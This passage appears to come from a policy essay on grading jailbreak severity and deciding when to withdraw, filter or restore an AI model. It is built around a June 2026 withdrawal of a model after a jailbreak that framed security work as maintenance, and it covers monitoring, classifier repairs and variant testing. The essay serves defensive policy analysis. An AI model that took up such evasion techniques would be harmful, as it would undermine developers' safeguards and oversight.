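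A harsh response to minor findings could also discourage people from reporting them. A company that relies on Claude might keep a jailbreak to itself if reporting it could take the model offline. An advocate of precaution could answer that developers should deal with secrecy by requiring reports, and should still act on what the reports contain. Still, people would be more willing to comply with that requirement if responses followed a predictable scale.

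### The case for precaution

The main argument for precaution is that a rare disaster can outweigh a large everyday cost. A one-in-10,000 daily chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million a day, more than six times the cost of withdrawal in the example. A withdrawal can also be reversed later, unlike a pandemic.

Almost any restriction would pass the test if its supporters could choose the probability freely. Restrictions can also contribute to a disaster, for example by depriving defenders of a model that would have found a critical flaw first. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe should therefore explain how it would happen and which essential step the jailbreak makes possible. Testers can usually check that explanation much sooner in cybersecurity than in biology, so it makes sense to restrict a model on weaker evidence in biology.

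Evidence of misuse can also arrive late. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation's safety after it answers. Since June, this has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A developer that found no misuse in its logs before then couldn't conclude that there had been none.

Better monitoring also weakens the case for withdrawal, since a developer that notices attackers can ban them before they finish. If the developer withdrew the model, those attackers might move to a service that monitors them less closely. On Fable 5, the new method flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, but that figure doesn't account for misuse the stronger classifier missed.

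Precaution also protects against developers that grade their own failures too low. But officials have an incentive to be too strict, because people will blame them for an attack they failed to stop but seldom for useful work that a restriction prevented. In Anthropic's case, the company was also fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and the defence secretary celebrated the June order. A grader who works for neither side would address both biases better than automatically raising every grade. Independent grading takes time, though, so somebody still has to decide what to do in the first few days.

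### June 2026 under both views

Suppose losing Fable 5 cost its users $10 million a day, or ten cents each for 100 million people. These amounts and the ones below are also invented.

On Anthropic's view, withdrawal prevented almost no harm because attackers could get the same results from weaker models, including Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. If 99% of the harm would have happened anyway, withdrawal was justified only if the jailbreak would have caused more than $1 billion of harm a day. The new classifier also fails the test on this view, because it blocked harmless requests and stopped hardly any harm. Its main benefit was helping to end the withdrawal.

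The officials thought the technique might give attackers abilities that only Mythos had. If attackers with those abilities would have done $200 million of harm a day, withdrawal was better than doing nothing as long as the chance that the technique provided those abilities was above 5%. It was defensible on June 12 to believe the chance was that high, because Amazon's researchers had tested only known and planted flaws.

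Withdrawal also has to be compared with milder options. Anthropic could have sent every coding request to Opus 4.8, as it already did with blocked requests. Filtering only security questions wouldn't have been enough, because the technique presented security work as maintenance. Suppose diverting all coding requests would have cost $4 million a day and prevented 90% of the harm. Withdrawal would have cost another $6 million a day to prevent the remaining 10%, so it would have been better only if the chance of harm was above 30%. The order ruled out this compromise because it barred foreign nationals from the whole model.

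The repair changed the result under both views. If the new classifier stopped 99% of the harm, at most $2 million a day would remain even if the officials' fears were correct, well below the $10 million cost of withdrawal. The officials could reasonably object that the 99% figure applied only to the reported technique, but withdrawal would still have been worthwhile only if variants restored at least 5% of the original harm. Once the repair was ready, the two sides should therefore have been testing variants, because that question would have been easier to settle than their argument over the original finding's severity.

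### Temporary measures while grading is unfinished

Anthropic promises to act once it has confirmed a jailbreak's severity, but confirmation can take days and an attack may take only hours. A developer should therefore start with a measure that is easy to apply and reverse before the grade is final.

CISA's guidance for urgent software flaws, as summarised by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, has a timetable that developers could adapt. Agencies decide within two hours whether a newly listed flaw needs urgent treatment. They collect evidence and start containing the problem within a day, then write a report with recommended next steps within three. For a jailbreak, the timetable could be:

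- Within 2 hours: rerun the technique on the current model, find out whether it is public, and save the relevant logs before changing anything.
- Within 24 hours: block the technique or tighten the filter. If a universal jailbreak is already public, gate the affected capability.
- Within 72 hours: publish a provisional grade, as a range if necessary, and list the tests that could narrow it.

The temporary measure should then expire unless a named person renews it and gives a reason. Otherwise it might stay in place because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it.

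Withdrawing a model before grading is complete should require additional evidence that attackers already have the technique or are likely to get it soon, that the possible harm is very large, and that no narrower measure would prevent most of it. A government that orders a withdrawal should tell the developer which test result or repair would end it. Otherwise, the developer has to guess, as Anthropic did in June.

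### When to rescore and when to lift the restriction

Developers should check the inputs to a grade separately, because they can move in opposite directions. Martinuz and Ceravolo give the example of a software flaw published in December 2025. After a week, it had a CVSS severity score of 9.9 and an EPSS exploitation probability of 3.5%. By day 30, a second organisation's assessment had lowered the CVSS score to 8.8, but the EPSS probability had risen to 64%. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in March. A team that followed only CVSS would have lowered the flaw's priority as exploitation became more likely.

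A developer should rescore a jailbreak after any event that can change its CJS grade, such as the jailbreak's publication, the release of a comparable model or a repair, and when logs show that attackers have used it. The developer should also schedule the next review in case nobody notices such an event. CISA's deadlines can also change with circumstances. For example, an agency may get more time to fix a flaw if it takes the vulnerable system off the internet.

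The developer should lift a restriction when keeping it for another day would do more harm than it would prevent. If the developer plans to lift it because the vulnerability has been fixed, somebody outside the team that built the fix should first test variants of the jailbreak technique. If 300 independently chosen variants all fail, the success rate for variants of that kind is probably below 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm the remaining successes could do.

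The developer should also find out who had used the technique before the repair, much as the US directive requires agencies to look for earlier break-ins. A repair doesn't take back what attackers have already obtained. For example, if the model revealed a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, the software's owner still needs a warning.

A lack of incidents during a restriction is weak evidence that lifting it would be safe, because the restriction may be preventing them. The developer can learn more by restoring access in stages, first to vetted users and then to the public, while monitoring for new attempts. The developer should be ready to reimpose the restriction if the technique or a variant starts working again.

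Tighter filters need an end date too, even though they cause less protest than a withdrawal. At $20,000 a day, the filter in the example would cost users $7.3 million a year. If a repair has removed nearly all the danger, the developer should return the filter to its previous setting.
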